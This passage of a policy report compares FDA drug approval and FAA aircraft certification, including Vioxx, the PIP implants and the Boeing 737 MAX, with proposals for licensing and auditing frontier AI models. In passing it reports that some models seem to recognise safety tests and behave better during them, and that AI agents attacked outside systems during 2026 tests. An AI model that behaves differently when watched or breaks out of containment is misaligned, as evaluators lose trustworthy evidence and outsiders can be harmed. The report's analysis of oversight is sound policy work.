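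Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, the figure in the Great American AI Act draft. The FRONTIER Act instead gives most of the work to a new under secretary, whose post it creates in one line of the definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill gives the office no budget or special hiring power, and requires it to write all the main rules within 180 days. The NSA has far more money and many skilled hackers, which is a good reason to involve it in tests of AI systems' hacking ability. It is less obviously suited to judging biological risks or a company's safety practices.

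A regulator with a small budget could check all 30 files, then fully test only the models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors or have weaker safeguards. If there were six of those a year, CAISI could spend up to $2 million on each and still have $3 million for everything else. But the developer's own file would largely determine which models got a full test, so the regulator should also fully test a few of the others, chosen at random.

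## How medicines are approved, and what carries over

Many proposals for regulating AI take the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton wants such a system. According to *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (IANS, 2026), David Sacks told G20 governments that it would be "a disaster". Both were talking about the FDA's control over sales, under which a company may not sell a drug until the agency approves it. The rule for human trials is milder and lets a company start testing a drug on people if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days.

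### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first studies a drug's dose and toxicity in the laboratory and in animals. It then applies to begin human trials, which normally come in three phases. The sizes, lengths and success rates in the table are approximate and come from FDA's *Step 3*.

| Gate | What the company has to find out or show | Size and time | What lets the drug through |
|---|---|---|---|
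| Laboratory and animal work | Dose and toxicity | Varies | The company's own decision |
| Application to begin human trials | Animal results, manufacturing details and trial plans | 30 days | No objection from the FDA |
| Phase 1 | How much people can tolerate, and short-term side effects | 20 to 100 people; several months | About 70% move on |
| Phase 2 | Side effects in patients, and early signs of benefit | Up to several hundred people; several months to two years | About 33% move on |
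| Phase 3 | Whether the drug works, and less common side effects | 300 to 3,000 people; one to four years | About 25% to 30% move on |
| Marketing application | Benefits that outweigh the risks for a stated use | 60 days to accept the file, then 6 to 10 months | The FDA's approval |

If 100 drugs start human trials, about 70 reach Phase 2, 23 reach Phase 3, and six or seven get past it. Most drugs that fail therefore do so before the FDA decides whether to approve them. The approval rule still affects those drugs, because a company that needs good trial results to sell a drug has a reason to run proper trials and to abandon a drug that does badly.

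The company's marketing application includes all of its studies, even the unfavourable ones. The FDA reviews whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether the label is appropriate, and whether the factory can make the drug reliably, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. Inspectors also visit trial sites to look for invented, altered or withheld data, as FDA's *Step 4* explains. The agency may ask an outside committee for advice, and a company that disagrees with a decision can appeal.

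These reviews are expensive, and companies pay for many of them. *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, lists the fee for a drug application with clinical data as $4,600,753. The FDA expects to collect about $1.5 billion in prescription drug fees that year, before adjustments, which is about 100 times CAISI's budget. If developers paid the same fee for each of the 30 model releases a year in the earlier example, the fees would total $138 million a year.

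Congress introduced the fees in 1992 because decisions were taking too long, averaging 21 to 29 months, according to Pharmacy Times (2025). A drug company can't choose its reviewer or withhold the fee after a bad result, so this is safer than letting a developer hire its own auditor. But the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), based on a workshop of drug and AI experts, warns that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies that pay, which gives them influence over the agency.

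Once a drug is on sale, doctors, insurers and manufacturers report harms to the FDA, which also searches health records for patterns. Companies must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days, the same limit California sets for critical AI safety incidents.

### Thirty days to object

Companies must notify the FDA and wait before testing a new drug on people. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), a company's application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, or sooner if the agency says so. The FDA can prevent this by issuing a clinical hold, which delays a trial or suspends one already under way.

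FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for a hold, which include an unreasonable risk to volunteers, unqualified investigators, misleading information for those investigators, and too little evidence to judge the risk. The FDA can also hold a Phase 2 or Phase 3 trial if its design plainly can't answer its question. Unless patients are in immediate danger, officials try to settle the problem with the company first. They can impose a hold by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days.

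After a hold, the company has to answer every objection, and the FDA has 30 days to review a complete answer. Even if there was only one objection, the company must now wait for the FDA to say that the trial may go ahead, whereas before the hold it could have proceeded if it heard nothing.

The FDA says it rarely imposes holds and more often sends comments. The comments are advisory unless they accompany a hold, but a company that ignores them may find its trial data useless when it applies to sell the drug. An AI regulator with a 30-day waiting period and no later approval stage would have less influence over developers.

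A waiting period is acceptable for early trials partly because so few people take the drug. In London in 2006, researchers gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men within a couple of hours, and all six soon had organ failure. They survived, and nobody else was harmed because nobody else had taken the drug. The FDA now lists giving a risky drug to every volunteer at once as an example of why it might put a trial on hold.

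A small trial of an AI model doesn't limit the harm so reliably. If 50 customers receive the hacking model and one of them is a criminal, that person could attack thousands of organisations that never agreed to take part.

The FDA is also trying to shorten the process. In September 2026 it launched a pilot in which companies planning early trials send their files in parts, according to RAPS's *FDA to test new approach to expediting Phase 1 trials*. The two-part notice suggested earlier for the hacking model would save time in much the same way.

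### Devices, similarity and planned changes

The FDA requires full approval for the riskiest medical devices, such as heart valves. Many moderate-risk devices need only a premarket notification, known as a 510(k) after the section of the law. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which usually doesn't require a clinical trial. Although this is called a notification, in practice the manufacturer has to wait for the FDA to agree. The standard fee for the 2027 financial year is $28,653, less than a hundredth of the fee for a new drug.

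This route's weakness is that small differences add up. In 2010, the manufacturer DePuy recalled its ASR hip implants after data showed that roughly one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. About 93,000 people worldwide had received the implants. Researchers later traced the US version's claims of similarity back through 95 earlier devices, some of which had already gone out of use because they failed too often.

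AI developers could make the same kind of argument. The EU's Code of Practice already lets them skip outside evaluation for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one. Suppose a regulator treated any model no more than 5% riskier than its predecessor as similarly safe. After 20 such steps, the risk could be about 2.7 times the original (1.05^20), although the regulator had never approved an increase of more than 5%. Comparing every model with the same reference model would prevent this drift.

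Under a law passed in December 2022, a medical device manufacturer can also ask the FDA to clear a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the software changes the company expects to make, how it will test them, and what could go wrong. For example, the plan for a hospital program that looks for tumours in chest scans might allow the company to retrain it on scans from new hospitals, provided that it still finds at least 95% of tumours in a fixed set of test scans. The company could then release updates that meet these conditions without another application, but it would need a new review before the program could start detecting a different disease.

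A significant change to a medicine's formula needs a new review. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) draws on this rule to suggest that if general-purpose AI models ever needed approval, major modifications by other companies might need it too.

### Europe's private inspectors and the PIP implants

In the EU, manufacturers of riskier medical devices get their certificates from notified bodies, which are mostly private companies approved by national authorities. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. This system resembles the licensed-auditor schemes proposed for AI. Its worst failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants.

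PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. The company's notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and PIP staff hid the evidence before inspectors came. Over that period, TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

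Purchase records could have exposed the fraud, because PIP wasn't buying enough of the approved gel for the number of implants it made. French government inspectors found the industrial silicone in 2010, after surgeons had reported that unusually many implants were rupturing. PIP's founder went to prison. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, but a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

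In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that device inspectors, known as notified bodies, had no general duty under the old law to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless they had evidence that something might be wrong. EU law now requires a surprise visit at least once every five years. A developer that releases a model every 73 days would release 25 models in five years.

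An AI auditor can use a developer's computing records the way TÜV Rheinland could have used PIP's purchase records. If the developer says it trained and tested one version of the hacking model, but the records show enough computing for three, the auditor should ask what the rest was for. An auditor who reads only the safety framework and the test reports would miss this discrepancy, as TÜV Rheinland missed the shortfall in PIP's gel purchases.

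### What approval prevented and what it delayed

US drug law grew out of disasters. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval scheme for frontier AI, uses this case to explain the law passed in 1938. That law required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could start selling it if the agency didn't object within 60 days.

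Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, tested that rule. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell it in the US. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept sending the application back as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 in the US, according to *Certified Safe*.

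Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the US market under a waiting period, although people often cite the case as a success for pre-market approval. The waiting period worked because she was stubborn and could keep restarting the clock. The system also had a large gap, because the company didn't need the FDA's permission for trials. The company had given the drug to doctors for some 20,000 American patients, including some of the mothers of the 17 American children born with defects it caused.

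Congress closed both gaps in 1962. Companies now had to get explicit approval for a drug and prove that it was effective as well as safe, and the FDA gained control over human trials. The agency also re-examined drugs that had entered the market since 1938. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products (31%) ineffective.

But the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year before the 1962 reforms to about 16 a year afterwards. He estimated that the reforms harmed patients, on balance, as much as a 5% to 10% tax on all their medicines would have.

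Critics replied that the fall had begun before 1962 and that many of the lost drugs were probably of little use. Countries without the new US rules also saw declines. Henry Grabowski and colleagues (1978) found that during the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the US and threefold in Britain. This suggests that regulation explains a large part of the American fall, though the two countries differed in other ways. Peltzman's estimate of the harm is less secure, because he judged a drug's value largely by how much doctors went on prescribing it.

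Evidence from the 1992 fees is more useful for judging speed. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster decisions funded by the fees saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at no more than about 56,000 years, even assuming that faster review caused all the harm from drugs of that period that were later withdrawn for safety reasons. Faster review with more staff therefore seems to have done more good than harm. Companies still had to run the same trials, so this doesn't mean that the FDA should have skipped the reviews.

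Delay remains a problem. Sexton, who favours compulsory vetting of AI models, cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved only in June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia had begun to use it.

Approval can also fail in the other direction. In 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial of about 2,600 people found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years (one patient-year is one person taking part for a year) among those on the drug. The rate was 0.78 among those on a placebo, a dummy pill. If a million people took the drug for a year, that difference would produce

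(0.0150 − 0.0078) × 1,000,000 = 7,200 extra cases.

A smaller trial could easily have missed this. In a six-month trial with 1,000 people in each group, researchers would expect about eight events on the drug and four on the placebo, and chance often produces a gap of that size. The difference in the 2004 trial also became clear only after 18 months.

But Merck and the FDA had an earlier warning. In 2000, another trial found several times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on an older painkiller. Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart, and the label didn't mention the risk until 2002. The FDA couldn't order the change and had to negotiate it. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes and further studies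 of drugs already on sale.

Drug regulators may worry more about approving a bad drug than about delaying a good one, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified, but nobody knows who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner. An AI regulator would have the same bias. If it held back the hacking model and criminals then exploited a security flaw in a hospital's systems that the model would have found, few people would blame the regulator.

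### Testing the comparison

The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition in a stated group of patients, so the company and the agency know what they are testing, even though doctors may prescribe it for other purposes. The maker of a general-purpose model can't list everything customers will do with it. AI Now Institute therefore thinks FDA-style review suits particular applications much better than the underlying models. The FDA is considering whether some generative AI medical devices should have to show competence in their clinical tasks, much as clinicians do, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). A similar test would be possible for a hiring tool but not for everything a chatbot can do.

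Before a major trial, the company and the FDA agree on a **measurable endpoint**, the result that will count as success, such as survival after five years. They sometimes accept a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measure that should predict the real one, such as a smaller tumour. That prediction can be badly wrong. Doctors once gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would prevent deaths. In a later large trial, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo.

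Nearly all AI safety tests use surrogates. For example, the number of simulated networks a model takes over stands in for the damage it would do in the world, but nobody has a large set of real cases to check how well one predicts the other. Some models also seem to recognise safety tests and behave better during them, which a drug can't do in a trial.

The FDA weighs a drug's dangers against its benefits, whereas AI regulators usually consider only danger. The AI Now Institute argues that developers should have to prove their products' benefits too. This would be reasonable for a hiring tool, because it either helps to find good employees or doesn't. Setting a minimum benefit for a general-purpose model would be much harder, and a regulator that tried would be deciding which uses of computing were worthwhile.

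**Randomised trials.** Some questions about AI suit a randomised trial. In 2024, OpenAI gave 50 biology experts and 50 students a set of tasks related to making a biological weapon. It randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A regulator could require a larger trial of this kind for every new frontier model, in which novices try to break into simulated networks.

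A trial like this can measure how much help a model gives one person, but not the chance that somebody will use the model to start a pandemic, because researchers can't run a thousand copies of the world with the model and a thousand without it. Random assignment also works best when treating one person doesn't affect the others, but a computer worm released by one user would attack people in both groups.

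Every tablet of an approved drug should be the same, whereas AI products keep changing. Completing the full series of drug trials and reviews in three years would be quick, but a developer that releases a model every 73 days would release 15 in that time. Change control plans would help with routine updates, but a new frontier model is more like a new drug than a new batch of an old one.

A patient who takes a drug usually gets both its benefits and its side effects, and a doctor can explain the choice. With many AI systems, the benefits and harms fall on different people. An employer benefits from a hiring tool while applicants bear the errors, and a hospital may suffer an attack by somebody else's model. The AI Now Institute stresses this difference between those who use a system and those it is used on. Medicine has exceptions, such as careless use of antibiotics, which breeds resistant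 bacteria that infect other people. But drug regulation relies heavily on informed consent, which the victim of a cyberattack can't give.

The FDA built its expertise over decades. It traces its powers to 1906 and had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, although that also pays for work on food and other products. AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until the FDA required companies to find out. This is a good reply to the claim that AI testing is too immature for regulation, because compulsory testing would improve the methods. It is a weaker argument for giving a new agency the power to block products, since the agency would make its worst mistakes while it was learning.

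Doctors and insurers also act as a check on the FDA, because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug they don't trust. Few buyers of AI models have comparable expertise or a professional duty to the people affected.

### *An FDA for AI?* and its critics

The idea of an FDA for AI dates back to at least 2017, when the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms". He argued that the inner workings of complex drugs and algorithms are hard to understand. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a new agency to license models above a certain level of capability. The same year, Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers might need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one.

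Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell assessed proposals of this kind in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum amount of experiment and makes permission depend on the results. They think that copying it in a simple way would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons:

- It is hard to say what the regulated product is. It could be the model, the model with its tools, or an application that another company builds on it.
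- For some harms, nobody can give a sensible probability, so a regulator can't weigh them against benefits as it would weigh a known side effect.
- Harm can spread from the user to other people.
- Many different parties train, modify, host and use a model, so there may be no single company to hold responsible.

Carpenter and Ezell expect regulators to learn from milder rules and better tests, which could make a workable approval system possible later. The FDA's history supports this, because the agency had 24 years of experience with the 60-day rule before Congress required positive approval.

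*Certified Safe* is more optimistic and answers some of these objections. It proposes that the regulator approve a large training run before it starts, then agree with the developer on a list of requirements and an experiment for each one. This design comes mainly from aircraft certification, the subject of the next section. Approval before training would let the regulator deal with a single company before anyone else could modify the model. But approval wouldn't establish how likely an unfamiliar catastrophe is, and *Certified Safe* itself lists the difficulty of designing reliable experiments among its main challenges.

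The legal paper *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an AI approval scheme would be more flexible than earlier ones because Congress could leave the detailed rules to agencies. But the FDA already has a lot of such freedom and still spent years on a sunscreen ingredient. Flexible rules would help only if the agency also had enough staff and firm deadlines.

Other critics object to any form of approval. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a drug, because the model might help with medicine, cyber defence and much else at once. It adds that large companies can afford lawyers and withstand delays, while startups and university laboratories can't. The concern about delay is serious, and evidence from faster drug review supports it. The concern about small firms depends on whom the law covers. If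 approval were required only above 10^26 operations, a university training models far below that threshold wouldn't need it, and a fee of $4.6 million would be trivial for a developer with billions in revenue.

### What to copy

Four parts of medical regulation would carry over fairly well. The table adapts them to the hacking model.

| Medical rule | Version for the hacking model | What has to change |
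|---|---|---|
| Staged exposure | Release to 50 vetted defenders, then 1,000 business customers, then the public, with a safety condition at each step | Check who the early users are, because even a few can harm many others |
| Clinical hold | The regulator can stop the next step on listed grounds, and must then give reasons and answer the developer's reply by a deadline | Require written reasons within days instead of 30 |
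| Duties after sale | The developer monitors real use, reports serious incidents and runs further tests that the regulator orders | Cover harm to outsiders as well as users |
| Advance clearance of changes | The developer can strengthen filters or add languages if the safeguards still pass a fixed test | Exclude new tools, wider permissions and publication of the weights |

A hold with proper rules would have been better than the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, when the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. A 30-day deadline for written reasons would still have been too long, because the government lifted that suspension after 18 days.

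Monitoring helps only if the regulator can act on what it finds, as the two-year argument over the Vioxx label showed. If a developer runs a model on its own computers, a regulator could have better information about it than the FDA has about drugs, and could stop further use within hours. Neither is true of a model with published weights, which is harder to recall than a drug.

Of the parts of drug approval, the FDA's final judgement that a product is "safe and effective" carries over least well to AI. A regulator could make that judgement about an AI system that does one medical task for a fixed set of patients. For a general-purpose model, it would be more honest to approve a particular form of release, with specified users and safeguards, and to state which dangers nobody has been able to test.

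## How aircraft are certified, and what carries over

Aviation regulators check an airliner's design piece by piece, then check the factory and each finished aircraft. They do this because the worst failures are too rare to appear in any practical number of test flights. The FDA, by contrast, can learn a great deal about a drug by giving it to a few thousand patients.

### From the application to the finished aircraft

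In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes seven phases:

1. The manufacturer briefs the FAA and applies for approval of both the design and its production.
2. The FAA fixes the certification basis, which is the set of rules that this design must meet. It can write special conditions for new features that the rules don't cover, and can grant exemptions.
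3. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that it meets each rule, whether by a test, an analysis, an inspection or a simulation. The FAA reviews the plan and sets the criteria for accepting the results.
4. The FAA audits the factory and its quality controls.
5. The manufacturer supplies its engineering data and flies the aircraft. FAA inspectors check that the prototypes match the design.
6. The FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design.
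7. The FAA issues a production certificate, which approves the manufacturer's system for building copies.

Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a manufacturer with a production certificate can get one for each aircraft it builds without proving anything further.

Production needs separate approval because a factory can build a sound design badly. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. The equivalent check for AI is whether customers get the version the auditor tested. This is easier than inspecting aircraft parts, because a digital fingerprint of the model's file can prove that two copies are identical. But someone still has to check the filters and tools used with the model.

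In aviation, the regulator and the manufacturer agree on the rules and the required evidence before anyone knows the results. Frontier AI has no arrangement this firm. Even under the EU's Code of Practice, no official has to agree in advance which test results would be good enough. The *Certified Safe* proposal would fill this gap.

Major changes to an approved design need new approval through an amended or supplemental certificate, according to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*. The manufacturer must apply for a new certificate if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost everything again, under the regulations reproduced on the website CustomsMobile.

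A manufacturer has good reason to amend an existing certificate rather than apply for a new one, because an amended certificate can let it keep following some older rules. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a study by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, the parts that change and the parts they affect normally have to meet the latest rules, while the rest of the aircraft doesn't need reassessment.

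Boeing's 737 MAX was the 12th variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and it had to meet a mix of rules from that year and later. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) notes that the FAA excused the MAX from having a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings, which had been common in new types since 1982. The agency accepted Boeing's argument that installing one would be impractical and expensive.

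### One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) limits how often a system may fail, according to how bad the result would be.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
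| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from British work on the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s. Officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that system failures caused 10% of them. They wanted Concorde to do better than that, so all its catastrophic system failures together had to be rarer than one in 10 million hours. They later assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 different failures of this kind and divided the allowance equally:

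10^−6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^−9

No manufacturer could prove this by flying. By the 3/*n* calculation used earlier for AI tests, it would need three billion flight hours without the failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many.

Engineers therefore calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a catastrophe would happen only if two sensors failed in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in a given hour is 10^−5 × 10^−5, or one in 10 billion, which is ten times better than the target. Proving the rate for one sensor takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which a laboratory could get by running 100 sensors for about four months.

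This only works if the failures are independent. If 1% of sensor failures had a cause that disabled both sensors, such as ice, the chance of losing both would be at least 10^−5 × 0.01, or one in 10 million, which is 100 times worse than the target. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for shared causes, including fires, burst tyres, maintenance errors and mistakes in the original specification.

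The FAA also says that no single failure should cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions, even if the manufacturer calculates that the failure is extremely unlikely. This gives some protection if the calculation is wrong.

Software needs different treatment because it doesn't wear out, and a bug in one copy is in every copy. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it lets manufacturers rely partly on development assurance, a controlled way of designing and checking the system that becomes stricter as the possible harm grows. For the most critical software, engineers link every requirement to the code and to a test, test every decision in the code, and have someone other than the author check much of the work. This makes errors less likely but doesn't provide an estimate of how often the software will fail.

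### A neural network has no parts list

Engineers can't link a requirement such as "refuse to help with a break-in" to particular numbers inside a frontier model. Researchers can explain some of what happens inside a model, but they can't combine the failure rates of its parts into a rate for the whole.

Researchers can prove more about small neural networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues studied an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks with 300 artificial neurons each. They proved, for example, that one network would never give a certain warning when the other aircraft was far away. Frontier models are vastly larger, and proving that one refuses harmful requests would require defining "harmful request" as a formula, which nobody can do.

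A more practical approach is to assume that the model will fail and surround it with simple parts that engineers can check. For example, the developer of the hacking model could run it on a machine with no route to the internet and passwords that expire after an hour. Testers can examine each barrier without understanding how the model works. This approach is the closest match to aviation's rule about single failures. But the barriers need testing too, since AI agents attacked outside systems during tests in 2026. The barriers also don't help when a customer asks for dangerous instructions and the model writes them.

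Developers can add redundancy by having a second model check the first. If each of two filters misses 3% of harmful requests, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.09% will get past both. But similar training probably produces similar mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote software for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

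An auditor can measure this by giving the second filter only the requests that the first one missed. If it catches half of them, the combined miss rate is 1.5%, about 17 times the calculated rate. Even that figure may be too low because an attacker, unlike ice on an aircraft's sensors, will look for requests that defeat both filters.

Aviation already depends on pilots, whom nobody can analyse in this way. The FAA doesn't think it is feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Instead, aviation relies on training, licences, simulator tests, a second pilot and limits on workload. That approach is useful for judging AI agents, but unlike pilots, who differ from one another, a million copies of a model may all make the same mistake on the same day.

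No combination of these methods could currently support a figure of one in a billion for a frontier model. It would be more honest to report the failure rate that an audit's tests can rule out, and then describe each barrier separately, including what happens if it fails.

### Delegation

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to decide on its behalf whether parts of an aircraft meet the government's rules. Boeing continued to pay the employees who did this work.

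There are good reasons to delegate. The employees know the design, and most aviation regulators do something similar. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation doesn't in itself make aircraft unsafe, provided the regulator stays closely involved. But US policy was moving the other way. In a 2017 guide, the FAA and industry looked forward to "progressively less direct involvement" by the agency in manufacturers' compliance work.

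A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 people in Boeing's delegated organisation while also doing their own certification work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Some 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

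Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with a fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward than those of the earlier 737, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail.

MCAS was originally designed for sharp turns at high speed. In March 2016, about a year before certification, Boeing's managers approved a stronger version that would also work at low speed. This version could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, compared with 0.6 degrees before. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If a pilot corrected its action, MCAS could activate again.

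The House committee found that people inside Boeing knew about several of the dangers.

| Date | What people at Boeing knew | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic" | No sign that any of the four authorised representatives who knew about it told the agency |
| 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | No sign that the representative who agreed to the plan told the agency |
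| 2015–16 | Representatives asked about faulty sensor readings and repeated activations | The representative who raised concerns in 2016 didn't pass them on |
| March 2016 | Managers approved the stronger version | The officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual hours later didn't know about the change until after the first crash |
| 2017–18 | Boeing delivered aircraft on which an alert about disagreeing sensors didn't work | A representative who knew didn't tell the agency |

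Federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond to such a failure within four seconds. But Boeing had no legal duty to share the 10-second result, and the committee acknowledges that some omissions broke no rules.

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew how to cut power to the tail control, and they landed safely. The captain recorded the warnings but not the step that had saved the aircraft. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft and countered MCAS more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

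The FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December, the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The inspector general later found that the FAA's response was consistent with its usual process for assessing risk after an accident, according to HSToday.

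On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

### What the inquiries found

The committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Democratic staff wrote the committee's report and that Republicans on the committee called it partisan. But two less political inquiries support much of the report's account.

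The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing hadn't updated some certification documents as MCAS changed, and that the documents sent to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The review also warned that complex systems can interact in ways the rules don't cover, so an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

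The inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA misunderstood MCAS and didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash. The inspector general's page still lists two of the office's 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on changed aircraft.

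Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement that included compensation for airlines and families. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

The FAA (2022) lists three problems with the original MCAS: it relied on one sensor, issued repeated commands, and had too much power over the tail. The new version compares readings from both sensors, activates only once per event, and can't overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. But the Senate Commerce Committee, then under Republican leadership, found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. This happened during recertification, when Boeing was already under intense scrutiny.

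Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. A manufacturer that wants to amend an airliner's certificate must now start by listing all the new systems and planned changes it knows about in a single document, according to the text on CustomsMobile. That list alone wouldn't have revealed the stronger MCAS, which Boeing approved almost four years after applying, so the act also requires manufacturers to report later changes that would materially alter their safety information. It requires FAA approval of authorised representatives and forbids managers to interfere with their work.

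### Applying the MAX findings to AI audits

An auditor should follow a failure through the whole system, including the people who are supposed to respond. Suppose the developer of the hacking model assumes that its staff will suspend an abusive account within an hour. The auditor could stage an attack at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time the response. Separate reviews of the model, the filter and the monitoring team might all be favourable even if nobody on the team was working at that hour.

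Late changes need close attention because everyone is under pressure to launch. If early customers complain about refusals, the developer might loosen a filter two weeks before release and consider the change minor. The auditor should receive a list of every change made since testing began and decide which earlier findings still hold. Boeing's change to MCAS shows why a developer shouldn't decide alone which changes are significant.

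Boeing's authorised representatives had the knowledge and access that outside AI auditors often lack, but several of them still didn't warn the regulator. Access is not enough if the people who have it depend on the company for their jobs and have no clear duty to report. An embedded evaluator should have a direct line to the regulator, a list of findings to report within a fixed time, and protection from dismissal. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms of engagement for auditors, so that a developer can't look for an auditor who offers more favourable terms.

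Paying the reviewers from public funds wouldn't stop managers from overruling them. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. An evaluator's written objections should therefore stay on the record when a senior official rejects them.

### Safety work outside approval

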